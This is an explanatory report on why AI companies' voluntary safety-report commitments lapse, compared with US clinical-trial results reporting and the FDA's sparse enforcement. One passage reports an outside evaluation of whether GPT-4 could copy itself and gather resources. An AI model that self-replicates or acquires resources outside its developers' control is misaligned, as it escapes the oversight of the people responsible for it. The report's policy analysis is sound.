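# Why voluntary AI safety disclosure commitments lapse, and what clinical-trial reporting shows about enforcement

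## What AI companies promised to publish, and why clinical trials are the comparison

Companies that develop large AI models usually publish a report with each major release, describing what the model can do, how they tested it for danger and which problems remain. Since 2023, most of the leading developers have promised governments that they will do this. When they made those promises, no law required them to publish the reports, and a company that broke its promise faced no penalty. Some reports came out weeks after the model, some were still missing when journalists looked for them, and some lacked detail that readers expected.

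Medicine has had the same problem for far longer. Drug companies and universities that run clinical trials have often left disappointing results unpublished. US law now requires many of them to post results on a public register, and it has been in force long enough for us to learn from how well it works.

### Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one to two pages to accompany any trained machine-learning model. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes two finished cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that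 detects toxic comments.

Mitchell and colleagues worried mainly about unequal error. Commercial face recognition had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and nobody outside the companies knew until the systems were in use. So they wanted test results broken down by group. They borrowed from medicine, citing a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule that trial results be split by age, race and gender, and they likened the card to TRIPOD, a medical reporting standard. Developers could adapt the card's sections to the case and did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques. The motive to publish would come partly from users, who could compare models and choose better.

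The system card grew out of a complaint that model cards cover single models, which seldom work alone. In February 2022 Meta published a pilot card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed, together with a paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022). Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that one product may use to flag harmful content and another to recommend posts. Someone who read only the classifier's card would not learn about either use.

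OpenAI extended the term to generative AI, first for its image generator DALL·E 2 and then, in March 2023, for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* is much longer and more worried in tone than the documents described in the 2018 proposal. More than 50 outside experts probed the model. The card covers risks ranging from invented facts to weapons, and compares an early version of the model with the released one to show what the safeguards changed. It also reports a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, which found that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI conceded that the card was not comprehensive and that its examples were cherry-picked.

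Companies often call a system card a "model card", and each kind of document tends to include material that belongs in the other, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, Google favours model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. A system card generally covers the system's intended use, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations, but no standard sets the format. "Safety report" is a convenient term for both kinds of card.

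A safety framework is a company's policy for all its most capable models, whereas a safety report gives the findings for one model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), frameworks set out how a developer will test for severe risks and which security measures, safeguards and accountability practices it will apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first framework to September 2023. Frameworks have grown fuller since then, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. Frameworks matter to disclosure because readers can check safety reports against them. If a company has named the result that would count as dangerous, an outsider can look for that result in the report.

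### The White House commitments, July 2023

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

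*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight commitments. In the sixth, signers "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should contain the safety evaluations the company conducted, significant limitations in performance, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Under the first commitment, companies also disclose their testing and safety procedures in these reports.

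A company and its critics can disagree about nearly every qualifying word in that sentence. The text has no definition of "significant". A new flagship model surely qualifies, but a faster version of an old model might not, and neither might a research tool built on a model already on sale. "Public" excludes models that a company uses only internally, a gap large enough that *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a separate list of disclosures for them.

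"Within scope" is harder still to interpret. The July text covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as part of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every important later model is covered. If it means the day of release, a company whose best model is less powerful than a rival's isn't committed to publishing anything. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the September version changed the standard of comparison to the company's own most advanced model. That covers the best model of a company behind its rivals, but not its smaller, cheaper models. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July wording. Neither version gives a way to measure "overall more powerful".

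There is also an exception for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which companies publish only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The exception has a legitimate purpose, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help someone else do the same. But each company decides what is responsible to disclose, and the text does not require it to say when it has withheld something.

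The commitments set no deadline for publication. The preamble mentions testing products before release and publishing the results, but a company could publish its report on release day or six months later and still satisfy the wording. Companies intend the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force.

The vague wording makes it harder to judge whether companies kept their commitments. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team separately judged whether each of 16 signers had met each of 30 indicators drawn from the text. The two agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, and the team attributed a good part of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. The team also notes that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

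### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) wrongly dates the summit to February 2024. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists 16 signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. xAI signed these commitments but not the White House ones, so any charge that it broke a promise to publish has to rest on different wording from a charge against Google or OpenAI.

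The commitments cover "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This includes models that only equal the best, which the July 2023 wording did not cover. The definition contains no test score or computing threshold.

The Seoul commitments on publication are broader than the White House text but less detailed. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, never mentions a model card or system card. In the opening passage, the signers affirm a set of current best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable and unsuitable uses. This wording is close to the heading of the sixth White House commitment but omits the list of what a report should contain.

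Paragraph VII also commits companies to "public transparency" about how they carry out their risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards. Its exception is wider than the White House one. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, and also sensitive commercial information if the harm of revealing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the fuller version with trusted actors such as its home government. Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

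The document's only deadline was for the safety framework, which signers had to publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025. There were twenty signers, and by METR's count twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025. A later METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signers without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The deadline did not produce full compliance, but it made the shortfall countable. Nobody can draw up the same list for Seoul's promise to report on models, because that promise has no deadline.

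### Missing, late and incomplete reports

A safety report can be missing, late, or incomplete. It is missing if a company releases a covered model and publishes nothing, late if people are already using the model when the report appears, and incomplete if it omits content the company promised. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described an example of each in April 2025. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail.

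Without a deadline, a company can say that a missing report is still coming and deny that it is late. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that documentation for Gemini was "forthcoming", and a week later none had appeared. The natural deadline is the day of release, because the reason given in the White House text is that users should understand the systems they use. But a company can dispute that deadline, since it is only inferred from the purpose of the promise.

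Incomplete reports are the hardest to catch. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. More than 90% gave the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found safety sections that warn of possible harmful content without giving a test method or an observed failure. Many developers on Hugging Face never signed any pledge, so these figures describe common practice in the field, not how often companies break promises. They also cover only the gaps a reader can see, and a card can look complete even if the company left out a test because it disliked the result.

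### Publication bias

Medical researchers call it publication bias when the people who hold results publish only the ones that please them. A made-up example shows how much damage this can do even if nobody lies.

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug for depression, and the drug does nothing. Each trial compares patients on the drug with patients on a placebo, and the results vary by chance. In four trials the drug group does better, by 4, 3, 3 and 2 points on a symptom scale. In the other six it does worse, by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 points. The average over all ten is zero. If the company publishes only the four favourable trials, and reports their numbers correctly, a doctor who reads every published trial will find that all four favour the drug, with an average benefit of 3 points.

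Knowing that ten trials took place would help the doctor most. Even if she assumed that the six missing trials showed no difference, her estimate would drop from 3 points to 1.2, and she would have good reason to ask for their results.

The real cases are nearly as lopsided. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a comparison of published antidepressant trials, covering more than 12,000 patients, with the FDA's own reviews of them. It reports that the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, and 11 of the 14 published ones conveyed a positive outcome. A reader of the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA judged 51% positive. Missing and misleading reports both contributed to a 32% increase in the drugs' apparent effect. Outsiders could work this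 out only because companies had to register their trials with the FDA when seeking approval, which *Effectiveness of antidepressants* singles out as the great advantage of the agency's data.

The bias is not always this strong. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that 4 of 24 trials were unpublished, and found no statistically significant link between a trial's outcome and its publication. Still, the average effect in the published trials was about double that in the unpublished ones.

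AI research is open to the same distortion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with positive results. Safety reports resemble trial reports mostly in who holds the information. A trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, learns the result first and may lose sales if a bad one gets out. An AI developer runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and has a launch to protect. Both can gain by withholding a bad result, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a missing result was bad or the test was never run. Trial sponsors, however, have faced registers, legal deadlines, public naming and the threat of fines, and researchers have measured how each affected the number of missing results.

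The comparison is imperfect because a trial has a planned main outcome and a date when measurement ends, while a developer can test a model hundreds of times under changing conditions. Some AI results are also dangerous to publish in full, which is seldom true of drug trial results.

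## The American law on trial results and how it has been enforced

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of clinical trials, opened in 2000 to help patients find experimental treatments. In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA). Section 801 of the act requires the sponsors of certain trials to register each trial on the site and then post a summary of its results, good or bad.

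For almost ten years, people disagreed about which trials the act covered. US laws of this kind often need a detailed rule from a government department before they can work fully, and the Department of Health and Human Services published this one only in late 2016. The rule took effect on 18 January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. Until then, competing readings of the act had undermined independent checks on compliance, as DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre point out in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020).

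### Which trials, by when and in what form

The law covers only "applicable clinical trials", in which researchers give participants a drug, biological product or medical device that the FDA regulates, rather than only observing them. The trial must also have some link to the United States, such as a research site there. Phase 1 trials, the small early tests of a drug in people, are exempt, as are feasibility studies of devices.

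These limits exclude most of the register, which held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) cites an internal FDA analysis in which fewer than 15% of studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to meet the definition. Many results can therefore go unreported without anyone breaking the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 those universities had 1,468 trials on the register that still showed no results more than 395 days after primary completion. Only four of those trials breached FDAAA, although that count left out older trials that a court had recently brought under the law.

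Each trial has one "responsible party", normally the sponsor, who may pass the duty to the principal investigator, the scientist who runs the trial. The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days after the first participant enrols and submit results within a year of the primary completion date. That date is when researchers last measure the main outcome, even if they keep following participants for other reasons.

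A sponsor seeking approval for a new product, or for a new use of an existing one, can postpone reporting results for up to two years by filing a certificate before the deadline. Any responsible party can request a waiver, or an extension for good cause.

Sponsors enter results in set tables, so they do not have to wait for a journal to accept a paper. The National Library of Medicine, which maintains the register, then reviews each entry for quality. The public may not yet be able to see results under review, so anyone who audits the register has to decide how to count them. DeVito and colleagues report that earlier research found the entries generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than journal articles. However, in reply to a petition, the FDA (2024) warned that readers generally cannot judge a product's safety or effectiveness from these summaries alone, because companies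 give the agency much more data when they apply for approval.

Set tables make gaps easy to see. AI safety reports, which have no standard format, lack that advantage.

A sponsor breaks the law if it fails to submit required information or submits false or misleading information. The FDA can then seek a fine of up to $10,000 a day, a maximum that rises with inflation and had reached $12,103 by late 2019. The agency can also ask a court for an injunction or pursue a criminal prosecution, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, can withhold grant money. When the rule came in, NIH leaders predicted "rapid increases" in the share of trials on the register, according to the University of Oxford's (2020) announcement of the audit by DeVito's team.

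### What the auditors counted

In *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, written years before the rule existed, Prayle, Hurley and Smyth (2012) identified 738 trials that seemed to fall under the act, all later-phase trials of drugs the FDA had already approved. Of these, 163 (22%) had reported results within a year of completion.

Prayle and colleagues also counted 727 trials outside the act, of which 76 (10%) had reported results. Before the FDA had sent its first warning letter, sponsors with a legal duty to report did so about twice as often as sponsors without one. Some of that gap probably comes from the kind of trial rather than the law, because later-phase trials were more likely to report anyway and they had chosen the covered group partly by phase.

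Congressman Henry Waxman asked the FDA to explain the 22% figure, and the agency denied that sponsors were flouting the law, as Hawkes reported in *FDA disagrees with BMJ study that found clinical trials were not being reported* (2012). DeVito and colleagues later concluded that the count included trials the act did not cover. The mistake was understandable because the register lacked the data fields needed to exclude those trials.

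The same problem affects a much larger audit, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015). The team wrote an algorithm, with advice from the National Library of Medicine, to pick out trials "highly likely" to be covered between 2008 and 2013. Of the 13,327 trials it selected, only 13.4% had reported within twelve months, and 38.3% had reported at any time.

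Industry trials reported on time most often, at 17%, compared with 8.1% of NIH-funded trials and 5.7% of trials with other academic or government funding, according to Duke Health, whose researchers ran the audit. Over the longer period, the rates were 41.5%, 38.9% and 27.7%, respectively, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines*. NIH-funded trials nearly caught up with industry given more time, which looks more like slowness than concealment.

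The 2017 rule made a better count possible because it tied each criterion to a field on the register. DeVito and colleagues wrote a program to apply those criteria and downloaded the whole register at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019. On 16 September 2019 the register contained 316,342 trials. The program removed 294,817 that the law did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due and 666 with a certificate of delay, leaving 4,209 whose results were due. The team left out trials whose entries were too incomplete to classify, to avoid wrongly accusing a sponsor.

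Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials, or 40.9%. Including late submissions, 2,686 trials, or 63.8%, had results, and the other 1,523 had none. The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The team counted results still under quality review as submitted, which favoured the sponsors.

Companies again did better than universities and hospitals. In the University of Oxford's summary, 50% of industry trials met the deadline, compared with 34% of other non-government trials and 31% of trials sponsored by the US government. Experience mattered even more. Sponsors with the most registered trials reported 66% of them on time, while those with the fewest reported 21%. This is consistent with the idea that large organisations have staff whose job is to file results. Once overdue, however, industry trials were more likely than non-industry trials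 to stay unreported. Companies may have preferred not to post some of these results, but the register does not record motives.

Submissions in both groups rose steeply as the due date approached. The deadline itself seems to have prompted some submissions, since DeVito and colleagues found no public record that the FDA had enforced any part of the rule.

The most recent figure is from the FDA (2026), which said in a news release about its reminders to sponsors that 29.6% of studies past their deadline and "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results on the register. It did not say how many of the others had reported on time.

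| Audit | Trials counted | Reported on time | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues, 2012 | 738 later-phase trials of approved drugs | 22% | – |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13,327 trials "highly likely" to be covered, 2008–2013 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, 2020 | 4,209 trials due under the 2017 rule by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | Studies "highly likely" to be covered and past the deadline | – | 70.4% |

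Most of the fall, recovery and steady climb in reporting shown in the last two columns could be an artefact. The apparent fall from 22% to 13.4% comes from two audits that drew on some of the same years but selected trials differently. The later jump to 40.9% is partly due to better counting. In the 2012 audit, sponsors reported results less often for trials the law did not cover, so including such trials by mistake probably lowered the early figures.

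The share of trials that have ever reported results also depends on how long after the deadline the auditor checks. No trial in the 2019 count could have been more than about 20 months overdue. The FDA's 2026 count may include trials that are many years overdue, whose sponsors have had far longer to report. That alone could account for the difference between 63.8% and 70.4%.

In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, though the FDA still exempts those that ended before the rule took effect if the product was never approved. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not disclose the period it had examined, so nobody outside the agency can tell how many of the older trials are included in the agency's 29.6% figure.

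DeVito and colleagues tracked the trend by repeating the same count every month for a year and a half, and found that the share of trials reporting results on time stopped rising in July 2018. In 2025, Califf and colleagues wrote, without giving figures, that industry was improving "year after year" and that academic sponsors were also improving but still lagged.

### From warning letter to Notice

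An FDA case usually begins when an internal system compares the register with the agency's own files and flags trials whose results look overdue. Staff then check by hand whether the law covers each trial, whether its results are late and whether the same sponsor has other results missing. If the trial still looks non-compliant, the FDA generally sends the sponsor a Pre-Notice, which asks it to correct any non-compliance and typically warns that the agency will check again after 30 days.

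A sponsor that does not respond adequately may receive a Notice of Noncompliance, the formal finding of a violation. It then has another 30 days to correct the problem before it can be fined.

Outsiders did not know how often the FDA took these steps until Reshma Ramachandran of the Yale School of Medicine and her colleagues obtained the letters through a freedom of information request. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reports that the FDA sent 58 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2021, one about a missing registration and the rest about missing trial information. It sent them in two waves, one in 2013 and 2014 and another from 2020, with what Ramachandran called a "huge gap in between". None went to a federal agency, although government-sponsored trials had the worst on-time record in the 2020 audit.

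The FDA sent its first Notice to the drug company Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, fourteen years after the law was passed. Acceleron had completed the trial in June 2017, so the results would normally have been due in mid-2018. The FDA sent a Pre-Notice in July 2020, and the company ignored it. The formal finding came nearly three years after the missed deadline.

By December 2023 the FDA had issued five Notices of Noncompliance. In July 2026 its public table, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, listed eight notices and no fines. The recipients were mostly small companies, along with a foundation and two individual doctors.

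For six of the eight, the table gives the date of a response letter, between three and a half and ten months after the Notice. A sponsor may have submitted its results some time before that letter, so these intervals do not prove that anyone exceeded the 30 days. They do suggest that the FDA was in no hurry to fine sponsors after sending a Notice.

The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). If both letters were formal Notices, the total number of Notices is at least ten.

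The FDA has been sending Pre-Notices more often. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 by 24 April 2026, compared with the 58 found up to April 2021. These counts imply that the FDA sent about 35 a year over those five years, up from about seven a year before.

Even so, the FDA has sent very few Pre-Notices compared with the number of trials missing results. On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or might not have passed quality review. That was more than ten times as many trials as it had covered in thirteen years of Pre-Notices. The agency called the messages "an extra step" before it considered regulatory action, so they added another warning before the Pre-Notice.

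Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, blamed companies that were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise sponsors, thought most lapses came from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who had to file, and added that some sponsors no longer exist. Two lawyers at Hogan Lovells said researchers tend to think about journal publication and may not know about the separate duty to post results (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). These lawyers have clients to defend, but the audits partly support them. Companies with products to sell have the best reporting record, when they should have the worst if concealment explained most missing results.

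### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

In February 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, with lawyers from a Columbia Law School clinic, petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more firmly. It asked for at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, a stricter approach to Notices, and fines for sponsors that still refused to report. It also asked for new guidance on enforcement priorities and a public list of Pre-Notices.

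The FDA agreed to the public list. On 4 December 2023 it posted all its past Pre-Notices online and promised to add new ones every quarter. It also agreed to consider the group's priorities if it ever revised its guidance. In a February 2024 letter, it refused the other requests and explained why it had not fined anyone.

Part of the explanation is legal. The FDA cited *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, for the principle that agencies generally have absolute discretion over whether to take enforcement action. This counters the claim that petitioners can make the agency issue fines, but it doesn't explain why the agency prefers not to issue them.

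The practical reasons are the work a fine requires and the FDA's limited staff. To impose a fine, the agency must prove the violation "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it more likely than not occurred. It has to gather the evidence and choose witnesses before it files a case, and the sponsor has a right to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal to a board in the health department, and the sponsor can then go to a federal appeals court. The agency weighs this work against its other duties, such as evaluating inspection reports on people who run trials, and considers where its staff can do most for public health.

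The FDA also argued that no algorithm can reliably identify the trials the law covers. Staff have to read confidential documents case by case before sending even a Pre-Notice.

Finally, the agency saw little need for fines because sponsors responded to letters. It described Pre-Notices as "very effective" and reported that all five Notices issued by then had been resolved. It also said its inspectors had found few violations in more than 430 inspections of sponsors and investigators since 2017. That finding is hard to reconcile with the audits. It would apply to sponsors in general only if the inspected ones were typical, and in the agency's own analysis two years later, nearly 30% of trials lacked results.

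In May 2018, an FDA analyst had already told DeVito and colleagues that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance and focused on repeat offenders and on trials of higher risk or greater public importance. Their audit the following year found no improvement, and they concluded that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines and other sanctions. They estimated that strict enforcement could already have brought in more than $4 billion in fines.

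They also answered the point about algorithms. Sponsors are legally responsible for keeping their register entries accurate, and are liable on the basis of what those entries show. If an entry makes a trial look covered by the law and overdue, the sponsor has broken the law either by withholding results or by leaving the entry wrong. The register keeps confidential whether a trial belongs to certain applications to the FDA. To avoid false accusations, the team left out trials whose status depended on that fact, so their method misses some violations.

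This seems a good argument for sending more letters and a weaker one for imposing fines. An agency can write to a sponsor that has probably broken the law, as the FDA did when it sent 2,200 messages in March 2026. To impose a fine, it has to prove the violation before a judge, and a sponsor facing a large fine will contest every doubtful fact. The petitioners' demand for 250 Pre-Notices a year looks modest next to the FDA's 2,200 messages, even allowing for the extra checking a Pre-Notice involves.

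Craven reported that Ramachandran's criticism concerned the FDA's choice of trials as much as its resources. She saw no "rhyme or reason" in the first three Notices and could not match them to the agency's published guidance. She argued that if money was short, the FDA should start with the trials that matter most to patients.

The FDA and its petitioners disagree about which trials should come first. The petitioners put NIH-funded trials of approved products first, and urged the agency to concentrate on products that doctors already prescribe widely. The FDA gives priority to unapproved products, partly because doctors can already read about approved ones in the labelling and in the agency's posted reviews. That reasoning is sensible if the labelling and reviews contain what a doctor would want from the missing trial, but it is weaker when a university has tested an approved drug and the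 company never submitted that trial to the FDA.

Fines may also work better on some sponsors than on others. Fagan (2026), in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, argues that penalties could work on large companies running late-stage trials, which have legal departments and may hide a bad result for commercial reasons. In a small university trial, the grant has often run out and the staff have left by the time results are due. Preparing the entry can take around 40 hours, with no money left to pay for it. Fagan proposes paying researchers on these small trials $3,000 to $5,000 for each complete upload and keeping fines for large commercial trials.

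Erik von Elm of the University of Lausanne was more hopeful about enforcement. In a comment on the 2020 audit, which the University of Oxford quoted, he predicted that academic sponsors would probably make "substantial efforts" if the FDA enforced the rule. He also suggested that universities appoint senior "transparency officers" to help investigators report. The American record contains no fines, so it can't settle whether he is right. Many sponsors ignored a threat that the FDA had never carried out, but that doesn't show how they would respond to one they believed.

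### What happens after a Pre-Notice

The FDA's preference for letters would be easier to judge if the agency published the share of sponsors that reported after receiving one. In its 2024 reply, the FDA calls Pre-Notices "very effective" without giving a percentage, and Califf and colleagues use the same phrase for the whole sequence of notices. The best available number comes from Ramachandran's team, which looked at the 57 Pre-Notices about missing trial information and calculated a median of 22 days until the sponsor submitted it. If the median covers all 57 letters, at least half the sponsors complied within about three weeks. But it may cover only the sponsors that eventually submitted something, in which case it doesn't show how many did.

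By April 2026, eight of the FDA's 232 Pre-Notices, or about one in 29, had led to a Notice. The share of sponsors that reported results could be well below the remaining 28 in 29, for two reasons. The FDA gives sponsors extra time when it thinks they are making an effort, so some cases will have been open in April. It has also closed cases without getting any results, for example when the company was defunct.

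Even if a very high share of sponsors reported after receiving a Pre-Notice, some of them would have done so without one, and a fair estimate of the letters' effect has to subtract those reports. In the count by DeVito and colleagues, sponsors had missed the deadline for 2,487 trials by September 2019 and had since submitted results for 964 of them, or 39%. This happened during the long gap between the two waves of Pre-Notices, when the FDA was sending few letters or none.

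The recipients were also atypical, because FDA staff had checked each case and favoured important trials and repeat offenders. A company that hopes to get a drug approved has more reason to answer the agency quickly than a retired professor with an unfinished register entry, who may not receive the letter.

The response to a letter also can't show how sponsors behave if they never get one. They may report more often because they have heard that the FDA is writing to others, or they may notice how few letters it sends and decide that the risk is small. Publishing the Pre-Notices could help, since other sponsors can now see who received them. The public tracker that DeVito's team set up to name every overdue trial might help too, and the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science was still updating it in November 2026.

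The March 2026 messages reached a much broader group than the Pre-Notices. But the FDA appears to have written to every sponsor whose results looked overdue, so there is no similar group without a message to compare them with. If results start to arrive, the reason could be Makary's public criticism, or the sponsors might have reported late anyway. To measure the effect of a reminder alone, someone would have to choose at random which late sponsors receive one.

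## Public trackers, reminders and parliamentary pressure on trial sponsors

In 2014, twelve years before the FDA's mass mailing, Maruani and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind. They took completed phase 4 trials, which study drugs already on the market, and randomly chose which investigators to email a reminder to post their results. Six months later, 24% of the trials in the email group had results on the register, compared with 14% in the control group, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*.

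Judging by the control group, more than half of the 24% of trials in the email group that had results after six months would probably have reported them anyway. The reminder added about one result for every ten trials. If the FDA's messages about more than 3,000 trials worked equally well, they would bring in roughly 300 extra results within six months. They might do better, since the FDA, unlike a team of researchers, can threaten a fine. Still, about three quarters of the trials in the email group had no results after six months.

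The same paper describes a 2023 study at the German trial register that tested emails on an easier task, getting investigators to complete trial registrations they had left in draft. Five weeks later, 11% of the drafts were complete where investigators had received an email, compared with 4% where they had not.

Reminders help sponsors who forgot the deadline or never knew about it, but a sponsor who would prefer to keep a result quiet can ignore a private email without consequence. Public trackers are meant to create a consequence by letting anyone look up a sponsor and see which results are missing.

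### How the two Oxford trackers work

Ben Goldacre's group at the University of Oxford, now the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, runs two trackers. The FDAAA TrialsTracker covers trials subject to the American law, and the EU TrialsTracker covers the EU Clinical Trials Register, a list of drug trials conducted in Europe since 2004.

The American tracker uses data downloaded from ClinicalTrials.gov. Its software picks out the trials that the law covers, using the same kind of test as the 2020 audit by DeVito's team, and works out when each trial's results were due. It then labels each trial as ongoing, reported, reported late or overdue. Overdue trials get a separate label if they have "cancelled results", meaning that the sponsor submitted results and then withdrew them. The site shows how many days overdue each trial is and ranks the sponsors. The group updates it weekly.

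The front page also shows the fines that the US government could have imposed, next to the fines it has claimed. The possible fine for a trial is the number of days its results are overdue multiplied by the maximum daily fine. Suppose researchers took the last measurement for a trial's main outcome on 1 March 2024. The results were due on 1 March 2025, so if the sponsor had posted nothing by 1 March 2026, the trial would be 365 days overdue. At the law's original maximum of $10,000 a day, the possible fine would be $3.65 million, and the inflation-adjusted maximum would make it larger.

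The total is useful for publicity but is a poor guide to what the FDA could collect, because for nearly all the trials it counts, the agency has never sent the Notice of Noncompliance that must come before a fine.

The European tracker uses a messier register, in which a trial conducted in five countries has five separate entries linked by a common number (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*). The tracker's software merges these entries. It treats the trial as finished only if every country's entry is marked complete or terminated and at least one gives an end date.

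If countries give different end dates for a trial, the EU Trials Tracker uses the latest, then adds a year and a short margin to find when results are due. In the 2018 audit, the margin was 15 working days, the time allowed for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, to publish results a sponsor had submitted. A trial counts as reported if its entry links to results.

The team still matches new sponsor names by hand every month, because sponsors type their names into the register as free text and one company may appear as both "GSK Ltd" and "GlaxoSmithKline Limited". The team also lists separately any trials that a sponsor may have acquired in a merger, so that they don't affect the sponsor's score. Each sponsor's page names its unreported trials, which helps universities that want to comply but have lost track of their own studies.

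### What the register gets wrong

A tracker can be no more accurate than the register it draws on. When Goldacre and colleagues downloaded the European register in January 2018, it had 31,821 trials. Two had completion dates in the future, one in 2041, and another was listed as finishing in 2000, before the register began recording trials. In 1,890 cases, countries gave different end dates for the same trial, with a median difference of 48 days.

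Of the 11,531 trials marked as finished in every country, 3,392 had no end date. Without one, the software can't calculate when results were due, so it leaves the trial out of the count. A sponsor that neglects its register entry may therefore look better than one that enters the date and then misses the deadline.

Trials without dates were also less likely to have results. Among those otherwise eligible for the audit, 22.1% had results, compared with 49.5% of trials with dates. If all of them were due, the overall rate would fall to about 41%. But the register also contained 5,754 trials that some countries marked as finished and others didn't, and 63.3% of those had results. Including them too would bring the rate back to about 49%. The errors may therefore have had little effect on the European average while making individual universities' ranks much less reliable.

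A bad register entry is not always the sponsor's fault. DeVito and Goldacre (2022), in *Trends and variation in data quality and availability*, examined the parts of the European register that national regulators oversee. TranspariMED (2021), a trial transparency campaign group, asked those regulators to systematically update the completion status of all trials.

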